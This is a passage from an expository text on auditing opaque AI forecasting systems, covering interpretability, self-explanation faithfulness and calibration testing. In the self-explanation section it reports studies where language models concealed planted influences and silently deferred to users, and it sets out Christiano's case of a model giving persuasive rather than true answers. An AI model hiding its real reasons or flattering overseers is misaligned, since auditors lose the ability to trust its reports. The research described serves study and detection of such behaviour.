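2. The second adds criteria stated in words, such as whether every step of a mathematical argument has a justification. A language model reads each text and scores it on each criterion.
3. The third is a language model trained on the texts themselves and on which of them people preferred. It may also use the scores from the other two, but nobody has to say what it should look for.

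The models are nested, because a program is a special case of a written criterion, and a written summary of examples cannot contain more information than the examples themselves. So the second model should do at least as well as the first, and the third at least as well as the second, apart from noise and training failures.

A model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen one that people passed over. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The articulability gap is the fully trained model's score minus the score of the model that uses programs and worded criteria. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, these scores were 0.792 and 0.665, a gap of 0.127. The fully trained model beat random guessing by 0.292, and the gap was 43% of that margin.

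The table gives one task from each field. The last column is the gap as a share of the fully trained model's margin above chance.

| Field | Judgment to predict | Programs only | Plus worded criteria | Full training | Share missed by the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Accepted answer on Stack Overflow | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 12% |
| Mathematics | Votes for answers on a question site | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
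| Law and policy | Public comment that drew an official response | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Academia | How often others cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Journalism | Placement on a news homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 5% |
| Fiction | Votes for stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Humor | Votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |

The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, fiction and academic peer review. Humor was easier to put into words than Spangher and colleagues had expected. Results varied considerably between tasks within a field, and two tasks showed almost no gap.

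An obvious objection is that the researchers simply failed to think of the right criteria. They had several programs propose criteria in rounds, and estimated what further rounds would add from how many proposals in the last round were new. Call that share μ and the last round's gain in score G. If the programs tend to find the valuable criteria first, the undiscovered ones should add at most

G × μ / (1 − μ)

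If a round gains 0.01 and half its proposals are new, the estimated bound on further gains is another 0.01. This bound can fail in early rounds. For a list of the BBC's most-read stories, it was 0.007 after the first round, but later rounds gained 0.018. It held from the third round on. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was flattening at about 0.668. The citation gap in the table is less settled, because more searching could still narrow it.

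The opposite worry is that the fully trained model does well by relying on irrelevant cues, such as the time of day a story was posted. Spangher and colleagues searched for such features and corrected for them. On the Reddit stories, this lowered the model's score toward about 0.73, still well above what the criteria could reach.

The gaps tended to grow with the number of people involved in a judgment. They were largest where a crowd decided and smallest where a few experts chose winners from a pool. This should interest retailers, because demand is the sum of many people's choices, but nobody has yet measured such a gap for demand.

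All of this concerns human preferences about texts, not stock or prices. Spangher and colleagues ruled out several other explanations and call what remains a gap, but they do not claim to have isolated tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced editor might have supplied some that the programs missed.

The gap also depends on who is explaining and to whom. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one language model label texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw only the labeled texts and had to write the instruction that would produce those labels. The researchers then used both instructions to label new texts and measured how well the labels matched. Of the 1,200 concepts, the models could pass on most of those that depend on a local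 pattern in the text. Stronger models might be able to pass on concepts about the structure of a whole text. Other concepts, such as "comic voice", seemed likely to remain impossible to pass on however large the models became, and examples did little to help. Yet people agreed moderately or well on 76% of the concepts that the models could not pass on. A vendor's claim that a judgment can't be put into words is therefore about a particular explainer and listener, and an auditor should ask who tried to explain what to whom.

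A retailer could do the same subtraction with its own data. Suppose that, with the same amount of stock, products are sold out on 8% of days under the current policy, 5% under the network, and 5.5% under a model limited to rules that the buyers and analysts have managed to write down. The written rules then account for 2.5 of the 3 points of improvement, and the company can decide whether the last half point justifies using a system that nobody can read.

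### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution divides the credit for one decision among the inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the network's order and what it would order without any inputs.

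A network might decide how many umbrellas to order from two inputs, a forecast of rain and a coming holiday. With neither, it orders 60. With rain alone it orders 80, with the holiday alone 70, and with both 120. An analyst can explain the extra 60 ordered when both are present with Shapley values, which average what each input adds over the possible orders of entry. Rain adds 20 if it enters first (from 60 to 80) and 50 if it enters after the holiday (from 70 to 120), so its share is 35. The holiday adds 10 if it enters first and 40 if it enters second, so its share is 25. The shares always add up to the total being explained, here 60.

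That looks like an explanation, but consider a second network:

| Rain forecast | Holiday | First network orders | Second network orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 | 60 |
| Yes | No | 80 | 95 |
| No | Yes | 70 | 85 |
| Yes | Yes | 120 | 120 |

In the second network, rain always adds 35 and the holiday always adds 25. For a rainy holiday week, both networks place the same order and get the same Shapley values. In a rainy week with no holiday, the first network orders 80 and the second orders 95. The first network had learned that rain matters much more when people are traveling, but the Shapley values split that extra effect equally between rain and the holiday, so neither value shows that the effect depends on both.

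Someone also has to decide what it means for an input to be missing, and the shares depend on that decision. A common choice is to fill in values from other products or other weeks, which can create combinations that never occur, such as a Christmas promotion in July. DeepStock's 190 features allow about 10^57 combinations of present and missing inputs, so in practice software estimates the shares from a sample of combinations or uses the model's structure to calculate them.

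Attribution is still good at detecting gross errors. If the supplier's postal code accounts for 50 of 120 umbrellas, something has probably gone wrong. But attribution only describes the network, so if the network has learned a false pattern about rain, attribution will still show a large and accurate contribution from rain. With tacit pattern knowledge, as with DeepStock's readable order rule, it is easy to see how much a signal contributes but hard to explain why it contributes that much.

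### When a language model explains itself

A network like DeepStock produces only numbers, but a language model that sets prices or reviews orders can also write out its reasoning. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. An explanation can be clear and sensible without being faithful, as in the stocking survey.

A common test is to plant an influence on a model's answers and check whether its explanations mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments that gave models worked examples in which the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted to follow the pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it, just as respondents in the stocking survey had not mentioned position.

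*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a thought into a model's private reasoning, for example that it should avoid naming Lincoln. Without a planted thought, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, gave the expected name in 99.7% of answers. This fell to 43.6% after a plausible planted thought and 26.4% after an extreme one. When asked to explain its answer, the model disclosed the planted thought in 35.3% of the plausible cases and 5.1% of the extreme ones. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, disclosed it in 14.2% and 1.0%. This is a problem for auditors because the models were less likely to disclose the less acceptable reasons.

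According to earlier work reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, as with a long calculation that it can't do in one step. But models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, and those later steps don't explain how they reached it. Pattern recognition is closer to the second case. If a model can get from the sales data to an order without intermediate steps, its written steps need not reflect how it chose the order.

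Larger models seem better at giving their reasons. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to explain a decision by making a small edit to the input that would reverse it. The researchers then gave each model its edited input to see whether the decision changed as predicted. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling in model size. An auditor can use this test on any system that gives reasons, without access to its internals. If a system says it ordered 120 umbrellas because rain was forecast, the auditor can remove the rain from the forecast and see whether the order falls.

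A stricter standard is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines this as a gain:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly altered question, then guesses the model's new answer, with or without the model's explanation. If guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 8 points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies a similar test with human predictors and notes that the gain can be negative when an explanation misleads readers. The measure suits an audit well because it scores an explanation by how much it helps an auditor predict the model's answers, not by how reasonable it sounds.

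The most careful measurement of self-knowledge is in *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each choosing between items of one kind, and gave each shopper random weights on five attributes so that nobody could guess the preferences. One shopper might strongly prefer condos with low ceilings. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, learned these preferences from 5,000 example choices without seeing the weights. The researchers then estimated the weights the models were using from their new choices, and separately asked the models to state them.

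The stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for the larger model and 0.50 for the smaller. Versions of the models without this training scored 0.10 and about zero on the same questions, so common sense could not explain the result. After the models practiced reporting the weights of other shoppers, the correlations rose to about 0.75. The practice also raised the correlations for preferences the models had not acquired in the experiment, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in the literature on people was about 0.80. People can therefore report fairly well on attributes they are deliberately weighing, which qualifies the finding of the stocking survey.

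A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. Such reports can suggest what to test but are too inaccurate to rely on. The experiment also depended on the researchers being able to calculate the true weights from the choices, and an auditor who can do that has little need for the reports. They would be most useful where the weights can't be calculated, but that is where there is the least evidence of their accuracy. Plunkett and colleagues tested only choices among options with several attributes, and they leave open whether the models introspect at all.

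Training can make a model's explanations more candid. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model that changed its answer to agree with a user's opinion without saying so in its reasoning. After training that rewarded reasoning that let others predict its behavior, the model first argued for the opposite answer, then said it was deferring to the user. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to describe its internal workings better than a different model could.

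When a retailer attaches a chatbot to a stock-ordering network, the chatbot's explanation of an order is a guess, because the network chose the order. The chatbot nevertheless writes the explanation in the first person, as if it had made the choice itself.

### Teaching people what the machine has learned

People can try to learn the skill themselves instead of asking the system for its reasons. Lisa Schut and colleagues did this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, a chess study that looks for concepts only the machine has.

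AlphaZero converts each chess position into a long list of numbers inside its network. When it considers a move, it also explores lines of play that it rejects. Schut and colleagues searched the space of those numbers for directions along which positions in the chosen line consistently scored higher than positions in the rejected ones. Each such direction is a candidate concept that has no name and is illustrated only by the positions that score high along it.

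Most candidate concepts are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters. They kept a concept as new only if they could rebuild its direction better from positions in AlphaZero's own games than from positions in human games. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of the network on positions that exemplify the concept. They counted it as teachable if the weaker network then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in new positions of the same kind.

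Finally, four leading grandmasters tried puzzles built on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often in the last round than in the first.

The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples, without definitions, much as trainee chick sexers learn by sorting live chicks while an expert checks them. This is the best evidence so far that people can absorb at least a little of what a superhuman system has found, but it is weak. There were four players and no comparison group who studied other strong games for the same time, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The method also recovers only a few of an unknown number of concepts. Chess suits this method unusually well, because the rules never change and strong programs can check any move within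 minutes. A buyer who studies a network's best umbrella orders has to wait to see whether it rains before checking them.

### Knowledge that nobody can check

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the general difficulty in his essay *Inaccessible information* (2020). People can train a model to predict anything they can later check, such as next week's sales. To predict well, the model may come to use other facts that nobody can check, and getting it to report those facts is a separate problem.

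Suppose a network correctly forecasts a jump in umbrella sales. The company wants to know whether customers need umbrellas or resellers are buying them up, because in the second case the demand will vanish. The network may contain information that distinguishes the two cases, so the company trains it to answer questions, rewarding answers that its analysts judge to be correct. A network that reports the information it uses to forecast would do no better in this training than one that gives whatever answer an analyst would find convincing. The two networks would agree on every question the analysts can check. They would differ only on questions the analysts cannot check, which are the ones the company needs the network to answer.

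Neither more training of the same kind nor a good record on checkable questions helps to tell them apart. This is the shock-syllable problem again, except that nobody has the list of syllables.

In *Imitative Generalisation* (2021), Beth Barnes built on an earlier proposal by Christiano to describe a possible alternative to training a network and then questioning it. The alternative is to search for knowledge in a form that people can use. In her example, every husky in a set of dog photographs happens to stand on snow. An ordinary network may learn to recognize snow and then fail on a husky in a meadow. A person who read the rule "a white background means a husky" would find it absurd.

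Applied to the shop, the procedure goes like this:

1. Write *z* for a body of statements about the world, such as "umbrella sales rise when the forecast is for rain".
2. People judge how plausible *z* is before they see any data. Call this the prior, P(*z*).
3. People use *z* to predict past cases. Given the circumstances *x* of a week, how likely is the result *y* that was recorded? Call this P(*y* | *x*, *z*).
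4. Since people cannot do this for millions of cases, other models learn to imitate their judgments in both steps.
5. A computer searches for the *z* that maximizes log P(*z*) + the sum of log P(*y* | *x*, *z*) over all past cases.
6. People use the winning *z* to judge new cases, and a final model learns to imitate them so that the company can do it at scale.

The sum in step 5 weighs a rule's plausibility against how well it fits the results. Suppose people give the rain rule a prior of 1 in 100 and a strange rule about the price of coffee a prior of 1 in 100,000. The rain rule gives each week's actual result a probability of 0.8, and the coffee rule gives it 0.95. Over ten weeks, these multiply to about 0.107 for rain and 0.599 for coffee. With the priors included, the rain rule scores about 180 times higher. After 100 weeks of the same pattern, the coffee rule would score about 29,000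 times higher. This suits a search for patterns that people lack, because a silly rule is unlikely to come out ahead by fitting a few cases by luck, but a surprising one will if the evidence is strong enough.

The method has serious difficulties. A few sentences cannot hold everything that a large network has learned. If *z* grows to millions of statements, nobody can read it all, and people would need other AI systems to help them use it piece by piece. If *z* is allowed to contain a neural network, people face the same problem of understanding that network. The search in step 5 may also find statements that exploit errors in the models that imitate human judgment, or false statements that people find persuasive. Finally, the resulting system may predict worse than an ordinary network, and a company that loses sales because of this has a reason to return to the unreadable one. Barnes proposed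 the method as a direction for research, and an auditor cannot buy it from a supplier.

### Should a company insist on a model it can read?

In the 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that trying to explain black boxes is a mistake when the stakes are high. In Rudin's view, an explanation that matched the original model in every case would be the model, so nobody would need the original, while any other explanation is wrong somewhere and the user does not know where. Rudin proposes building models whose actual workings people can follow.

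Rudin argues that using a readable model often loses little or no accuracy when the data has meaningful columns, such as age or number of past orders, though most people assume otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, a readable model with three short rules about age, sex and prior offenses predicted rearrest in data from a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. More generally, when a dataset allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. People who can read a model can also catch typing errors in its inputs, which may otherwise decide whether someone is released.

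The zone rules that won Amazon's routing contest and Alibaba's readable order rule both fit this view. The idea also extends beyond small models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a recipe for language models that can trace each output to words in the input, named concepts and similar examples in the training data. The recipe changes every stage of training.

The philosopher Alex John London reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still unclear. They were right to do so, because careful trials and long experience can show that a treatment helps even when nobody knows why. Many other treatments had convincing explanations but turned out to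 be useless or harmful, so an explanation can make people trust something that does not work. London argues that if a readable diagnostic system misses more cancers than an unreadable one, choosing it harms some patients for the sake of an explanation. He asks instead for proof that the system is accurate in its specific intended use, a standard close to reliabilism.

Rudin and London disagree less in principle than their papers' titles suggest. Rudin does not ask anyone to give up much accuracy for readability, and London has no reason to prefer an unreadable model to an equally accurate readable one. They differ mainly on how often a readable model can be as accurate. A company can test this for its own task by giving a competent team a few months to build the best readable model it can, then comparing it with the unreadable one on the same products. The gaps that Spangher and colleagues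 measured suggest that the loss of accuracy will vary widely, from almost none for news homepages to a large one for fiction.

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model, whose rules people could read, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the care that saved them. A neural network was the most accurate on those records, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that they could not see.

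Rudin's side can point out that someone found the error by reading a rule, before it reached a patient. London's side can reply that accuracy on old records is not the same as accuracy in the intended use, and that a proper trial would have exposed the problem. Both are right, but the trial would have exposed it by harming patients. A shop that discovers an error this way is left with some unsold umbrellas, so a retailer can rely on London's kind of evidence much more often than a hospital can.

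## Checking stated confidence against outcomes

A network that cannot explain its umbrella order may still be able to give a probability for demand, such as a 90% chance that customers will want 120 or fewer before the next delivery. The company can check such forecasts without knowing how the network made them, by counting how often demand exceeds the stated level and comparing that rate with 10%.

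Stated probabilities are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. American weather forecasters are well calibrated, but most confident people are not, so nobody should assume that a machine is. If a machine gives a 90% chance that weekly demand will stay below a certain level, a single week above that level proves little, because the forecast allows for one such week in ten.

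### Scoring a probability

Analysts usually plot calibration on a reliability diagram. Suppose a system gives the chance that each product will sell out in the coming week. An analyst groups the forecasts by stated chance, such as all those near 30%, and calculates the share of each group that sold out. Each group becomes a point on the diagram, with the stated chance on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie along the diagonal. If 42 of 100 products with a stated chance of 30% sold out, their point lies above the diagonal, and the system underestimates the chance of selling out in that range. The diagram should also show the number of forecasts behind each point, because a group of eight can be far from the diagonal by luck.

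The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a single number in 1950. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference over *N* forecasts:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × the sum of (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% costs 0.04 if the product sells out and 0.64 if it doesn't. Squaring the difference gives the forecaster a reason to be honest. If the real chance is *q*, the expected cost of stating *p* is

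*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on *p*, so a forecaster does best by stating *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. Without the square, a forecaster who believed the chance was 70% would do best by stating 100%.

Calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose a product sells out in 20% of weeks. One forecaster gives 20% every week, which is perfectly calibrated and tells the buyer nothing about any particular week. Another gives 80% in a fifth of the weeks and 5% in the rest, and is also calibrated. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.07. The difference appears when the score is split into three parts:

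Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens, so it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for both forecasters. Miscalibration is zero for both. Resolution measures how far the groups' observed frequencies spread around the long-run average. It is zero for the constant forecast and 0.09 for the other.

### From a probability to an order

A stock-ordering system needs to forecast an amount, not just a yes or no. A quantile forecast gives the level that demand will stay at or below with a stated probability. If 120 is the 90% quantile for weekly demand, demand should exceed 120 in one week out of ten.

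The newsvendor rule shows which quantile a company should stock to. It is named after a newspaper seller who decides each morning how many copies to buy. It uses the two costs from the textbook stock-ordering loss, *b* for each unit short and *h* for each unit left over. One more unit saves *b* if demand turns out to be above the current stock, and costs *h* if it doesn't. The seller should keep adding units until the two expected amounts are equal, which happens when

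probability that demand is at or below the stock level = *b* / (*b* + *h*)

With *b* = 9 and *h* = 1, the answer is the 90% quantile. If there is a 15% chance that demand will exceed the stock, one more umbrella saves 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 on average and costs 0.85, so it is worth buying. At 10%, both amounts are 0.90.

The matching score is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. For a forecast *Q* of the quantile at level τ and actual demand *y*, it is

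τ × (*y* − *Q*) if *y* is at or above *Q*

(1 − τ) × (*Q* − *y*) if *y* is below *Q*

At the 90% quantile, the pinball loss is the textbook stock-ordering loss with a cost of 0.9 per unit short (*b*) and 0.1 per unit left over (*h*). A forecaster with a lower pinball loss at the right level would therefore have saved the company money, though a better-calibrated forecaster might not have.

Suppose half of all weeks are wet. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100 in a dry week and any number from 100 to 200 in a wet one. Stocking 180 every week covers demand 90% of the time, and so does stocking 90 in dry weeks and 190 in wet ones, so counting the weeks when demand exceeded the stock would not distinguish the two methods. But if each unit short costs *b* = 9 and each unit left over costs *h* = 1, the first method costs 90 a week on average and the second costs 45.

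The newsvendor rule also lets an auditor test a policy that never states a probability. DeepStock gives only a target for total stock. If a company has set *b* at 9 and *h* at 1, a target of 120 is good only if demand over the period it has to cover will stay at or below 120 about 90% of the time. The auditor can therefore treat each target as a 90% forecast and count how often demand stays at or below it. Alibaba doesn't set these two costs, so an auditor of DeepStock would first have to agree on their ratio with the company.

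### How many misses are too many

Say the company has 200 umbrella cycles on record, each running from one delivery to the next, and the 90% forecast is accurate. Demand should go above it about 20 times. If the cycles are independent, the standard deviation is

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

so counts between about 12 and 28 are unremarkable. A count of 34 is more than three standard deviations too high. An accurate forecast would produce 34 or more about once in 650 such records, which is strong evidence of miscalibration. The "90%" level has in fact held 83% of the time. By the newsvendor rule, that is the right level for a company that loses about 5 on each missed sale, not 9. A count of 6 would also be a bad sign, because it would mean the company was paying to store umbrellas it didn't need.

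The count doesn't require complete sales records. If the company stocked exactly to the forecast, a sell-out shows that demand reached that level. But the pinball loss for that cycle can't be calculated, because nobody knows how far demand went beyond the forecast.

The calculation does depend on independence, which retail data rarely have. Suppose the 200 cases are 20 products over the same 10 weeks. One wet week can push demand for umbrellas, raincoats and boots over their levels together. If ρ is the correlation between misses on two products in the same week, and *m* is the number of products, the variance of the count grows by the factor

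1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With ρ at 0.3 and 20 products, the variance is multiplied by 6.7. The standard deviation rises from 4.2 to about 11, so 34 misses are only 1.3 standard deviations above the expected 20. The 200 cases provide as much information as about 30 independent ones.

Adding more products hardly helps. If every pair of products had a correlation of 0.3, a million products over 10 weeks would be equivalent to only about 33 independent cases. Real assortments are more varied, so the true figure would be higher. Still, a vendor who reports a million forecasts from one quarter should also report how many separate weeks they cover.

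### The same count in banking

Banks have had to do this count since the 1990s. A bank's model gives a daily value-at-risk, the loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, and a day with a bigger loss is an exception. The *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, bases a supervisory system on the number of exceptions. Backtesting here means comparing past forecasts with outcomes, though elsewhere it usually means replaying a policy on old data.

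The economist Paul Kupiec published the standard test in 1995. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives it in this form, where *p* is the promised rate of exceptions, T₁ is the number of exceptions, T₀ is the number of other days, and π = T₁ / (T₀ + T₁) is the observed rate:

LR = −2 × log [ (1 − *p*)^T₀ × *p*^T₁ / ( (1 − π)^T₀ × π^T₁ ) ]

The fraction compares how likely the record is under the promised rate with how likely it is under the observed rate. LR is zero if the two rates match and grows as they move apart. An accurate model gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The umbrella record, with 34 misses in 200, gives 9.2. Kupiec's test also assumes that exceptions are independent.

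Supervisors check bank-wide models over 250 trading days, during which an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones and gives the probabilities on which they are based. The middle zone, originally yellow, is now called amber. The multiplier in the table helps determine how much capital the bank must hold.

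| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance if true coverage is 99% | If it is 98% | If it is 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceptions as it should on average, but it still has a 44% chance of ending the year in the green zone. The Basel Committee rejected a single pass mark because any cutoff would fail some accurate models or pass some inaccurate ones. In the amber zone, the supervisor asks for more information about the model before acting.

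The same method works for other sample sizes and levels. Amber begins at the lowest count where an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of that many exceptions or fewer, and red begins where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 200 umbrella cycles at the 90% level, amber runs from 27 to 36 and red starts at 37. The 34 misses would fall near the top of amber, because the Basel boundary for red is cautious.

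Errors in stated confidence show up sooner for retailers using a 90% level than for banks using 99%, because the 90% level produces ten times as many expected misses. A retailer that promises 99% availability loses this advantage.

Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, measured how often these tests reject a wrong model. Lopez simulated 1,000 records of 250 days each, in a market whose volatility changed from day to day, and used them to test seven wrong models. Kupiec's test rejected the models between 5% and 82% of the time, and it rejected five of the seven less than a third of the time. The tests were set to reject an accurate model 5% of the time, so Kupiec's test had practically no ability to detect the error in the model it rejected least often. This is less alarming because the two models rejected least often were close to the true one.

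One reason for the low rates is that Kupiec's test ignores when exceptions happen. A model that ignores changing volatility can have the right number of exceptions over a year, with most of them in a few turbulent weeks. A test by the economist Peter Christoffersen also checks whether an exception makes another one more likely the next day. In Lopez's simulations, it caught each wrong model more often than Kupiec's test did, though usually by only a few percentage points. For a shop, 20 umbrella misses in 200 cycles is the right number, but it would still be a problem if 15 of them came in one rainy autumn.

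Some of the bookkeeping rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* would suit a retailer too. If the loss or the forecast for a day is missing, the day counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing data. The bank must document and explain every exception. It also counts exceptions twice, once using its actual results and once using the results it would have had without that day's trading, and the higher count applies. A retailer needs a similar second count when a manager announces a promotion after the network has made its forecast, because the extra demand is little evidence of how well the network forecasts.

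### Errors that cancel out

The same forecast every week, that demand will not exceed 180 umbrellas, is right 90% of the time. But demand never exceeds 180 in dry weeks and does so in 20% of wet weeks, so an auditor who looks only at the overall figure will miss the problem.

Time series foundation models are large networks trained on many kinds of data recorded over time, such as sales, traffic and temperatures. They can forecast a new series without further training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that five of these models were consistently better calibrated than two baseline methods and tended to be neither overconfident nor underconfident. This result came from pooling the forecasts for all the steps ahead.

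*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 datasets. It measured the average gap between the stated and observed shares of outcomes at nine levels, from 10% to 90%. With all forecasts pooled, the gap ranged from about 5 percentage points for the best models to 15 for the worst, Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of the outcomes. Measuring the gap separately for each step ahead and then averaging made it 40% larger on average, because near and distant forecasts were wrong in different ways and pooling let some of the errors cancel.

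Grouping the forecasts by predicted value revealed errors that did not show in the overall results. When one model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of the outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When another predicted traffic congestion, 29% of the measured speeds were above its 90% quantile. Both models' forecasts were too extreme, but they looked well calibrated overall because their errors at high and low predictions went in opposite directions. A stock-ordering network with the same fault would order too much of the products it expected to sell best and too little of those it expected to sell worst. An auditor can easily check for this without knowing anything about the products.

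Calibration by group requires stated probabilities to match outcomes within each group the company cares about. The company lists these groups, which may overlap, such as seasonal goods, new products, small shops and forecasts above 100 units, and checks each one. Computer scientists call a strong version of this multicalibration. Their repair procedure finds a group and a range of forecasts where the outcomes differ from the stated probability, shifts those forecasts to match, and repeats until no listed group is off by more than a set tolerance. Every repair lowers the Brier score on the data used, so the process has to stop.

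Checking stated confidence against outcomes requires a lot of data. In a group with 20 independent cycles, forecasts made at 90% confidence should miss twice, give or take 1.3, so 20 cycles are too few to tell whether the forecasts are right 90% of the time or 83%. With 50 groups and a 5% false alarm rate, two or three accurate groups will look bad by chance, so the auditor should require stronger evidence before flagging any one group. The check also covers only the groups on the list.

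### Correcting the numbers without retraining

Once a company knows that the network's 90% level holds only 83% of the time, it can recalibrate by correcting the label without changing the network. For example, if the level labeled 95% holds 90% of the time, the company can stock to that level instead. On one set of traffic data, recalibration raised the coverage of a model's 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

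A single correction for all forecasts can't remove errors that differ between them. If the 90% level holds 95% of the time one week ahead and 85% of the time four weeks ahead, raising it helps the distant forecasts and makes the near ones worse. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, the most common recalibration method cut the pooled error by 37%, but it cut the error by only 19% when measured step by step and 15% when measured by size of forecast. These figures come from correcting the models on early data and testing them on later data. Drawing the correction data at random from the whole period cut the pooled error by 67%, so a vendor who tests a correction that way will overstate how much it helps.

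Conformal prediction is a form of correction that comes with a guarantee. Suppose the company has 99 past cycles that the network did not train on:

1. For each cycle, subtract the network's 90% forecast from actual demand.
2. Sort the 99 differences from lowest to highest and take the 90th. In general, with *n* cases, take number 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.
3. Add it to the next forecast. If it is 14 and the network's forecast is 120, the corrected level is 134.

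Demand in the next cycle has at least a 90% chance of staying at or below the corrected level, whatever network made the forecast. If the next cycle is just like the other 99, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

The guarantee depends on the new cycle being like the old ones. Technically, it assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. A trend, a new competitor or a change of season violates this assumption, and so does using 99 products from one week to correct a forecast for a different week. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the corrected level could still be too low in every wet week. A company can run the procedure separately for wet and dry weeks, but then it needs enough past cases of each. The guarantee also doesn't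 make the forecast informative, because a poor network simply gets a larger correction.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed calibration in 1982 as a test of weather forecasters. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) explains that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra later proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can produce forecasts that always turn out to be calibrated.

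The charlatan chooses forecasts by checking their own record and tossing a coin. Suppose they have forecast a 40% chance of rain on 100 days and a 50% chance on another 100, and it rained on 45 days in each group. That is five more rainy days than the 40% forecasts implied and five fewer than the 50% forecasts implied. For tomorrow, the charlatan tosses a fair coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

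| | Coin picks 40% | Coin picks 50% | Average change in total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5 becomes 5.6 | 5 becomes 4.5 | +0.05 |
| No rain | 5 becomes 4.6 | 5 becomes 5.5 | +0.05 |

The average change is the same whether it rains or not, so the charlatan doesn't need to know which will happen. An error that grows by 0.05 a day leaves the forecasts off by about five percentage points in the long run, half the distance between the two labels. With labels one point apart, the forecasts are off by about half a point. If the two errors are unequal, the charlatan uses a weighted coin. It can't rain on fewer than 0% of days or more than 100%, so somewhere along the scale the labels must switch from too much rain to too little. The charlatan can therefore always find either a label with no error or a suitable pair. The method works even against an opponent who controls the weather, provided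 the opponent can't see how the coin lands before choosing.

Regular recalibration adjusts a system's stated confidence to match how often it has been right, even if its underlying forecasts contain little information. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of knowledge, especially if someone has been tuning the system to have one.

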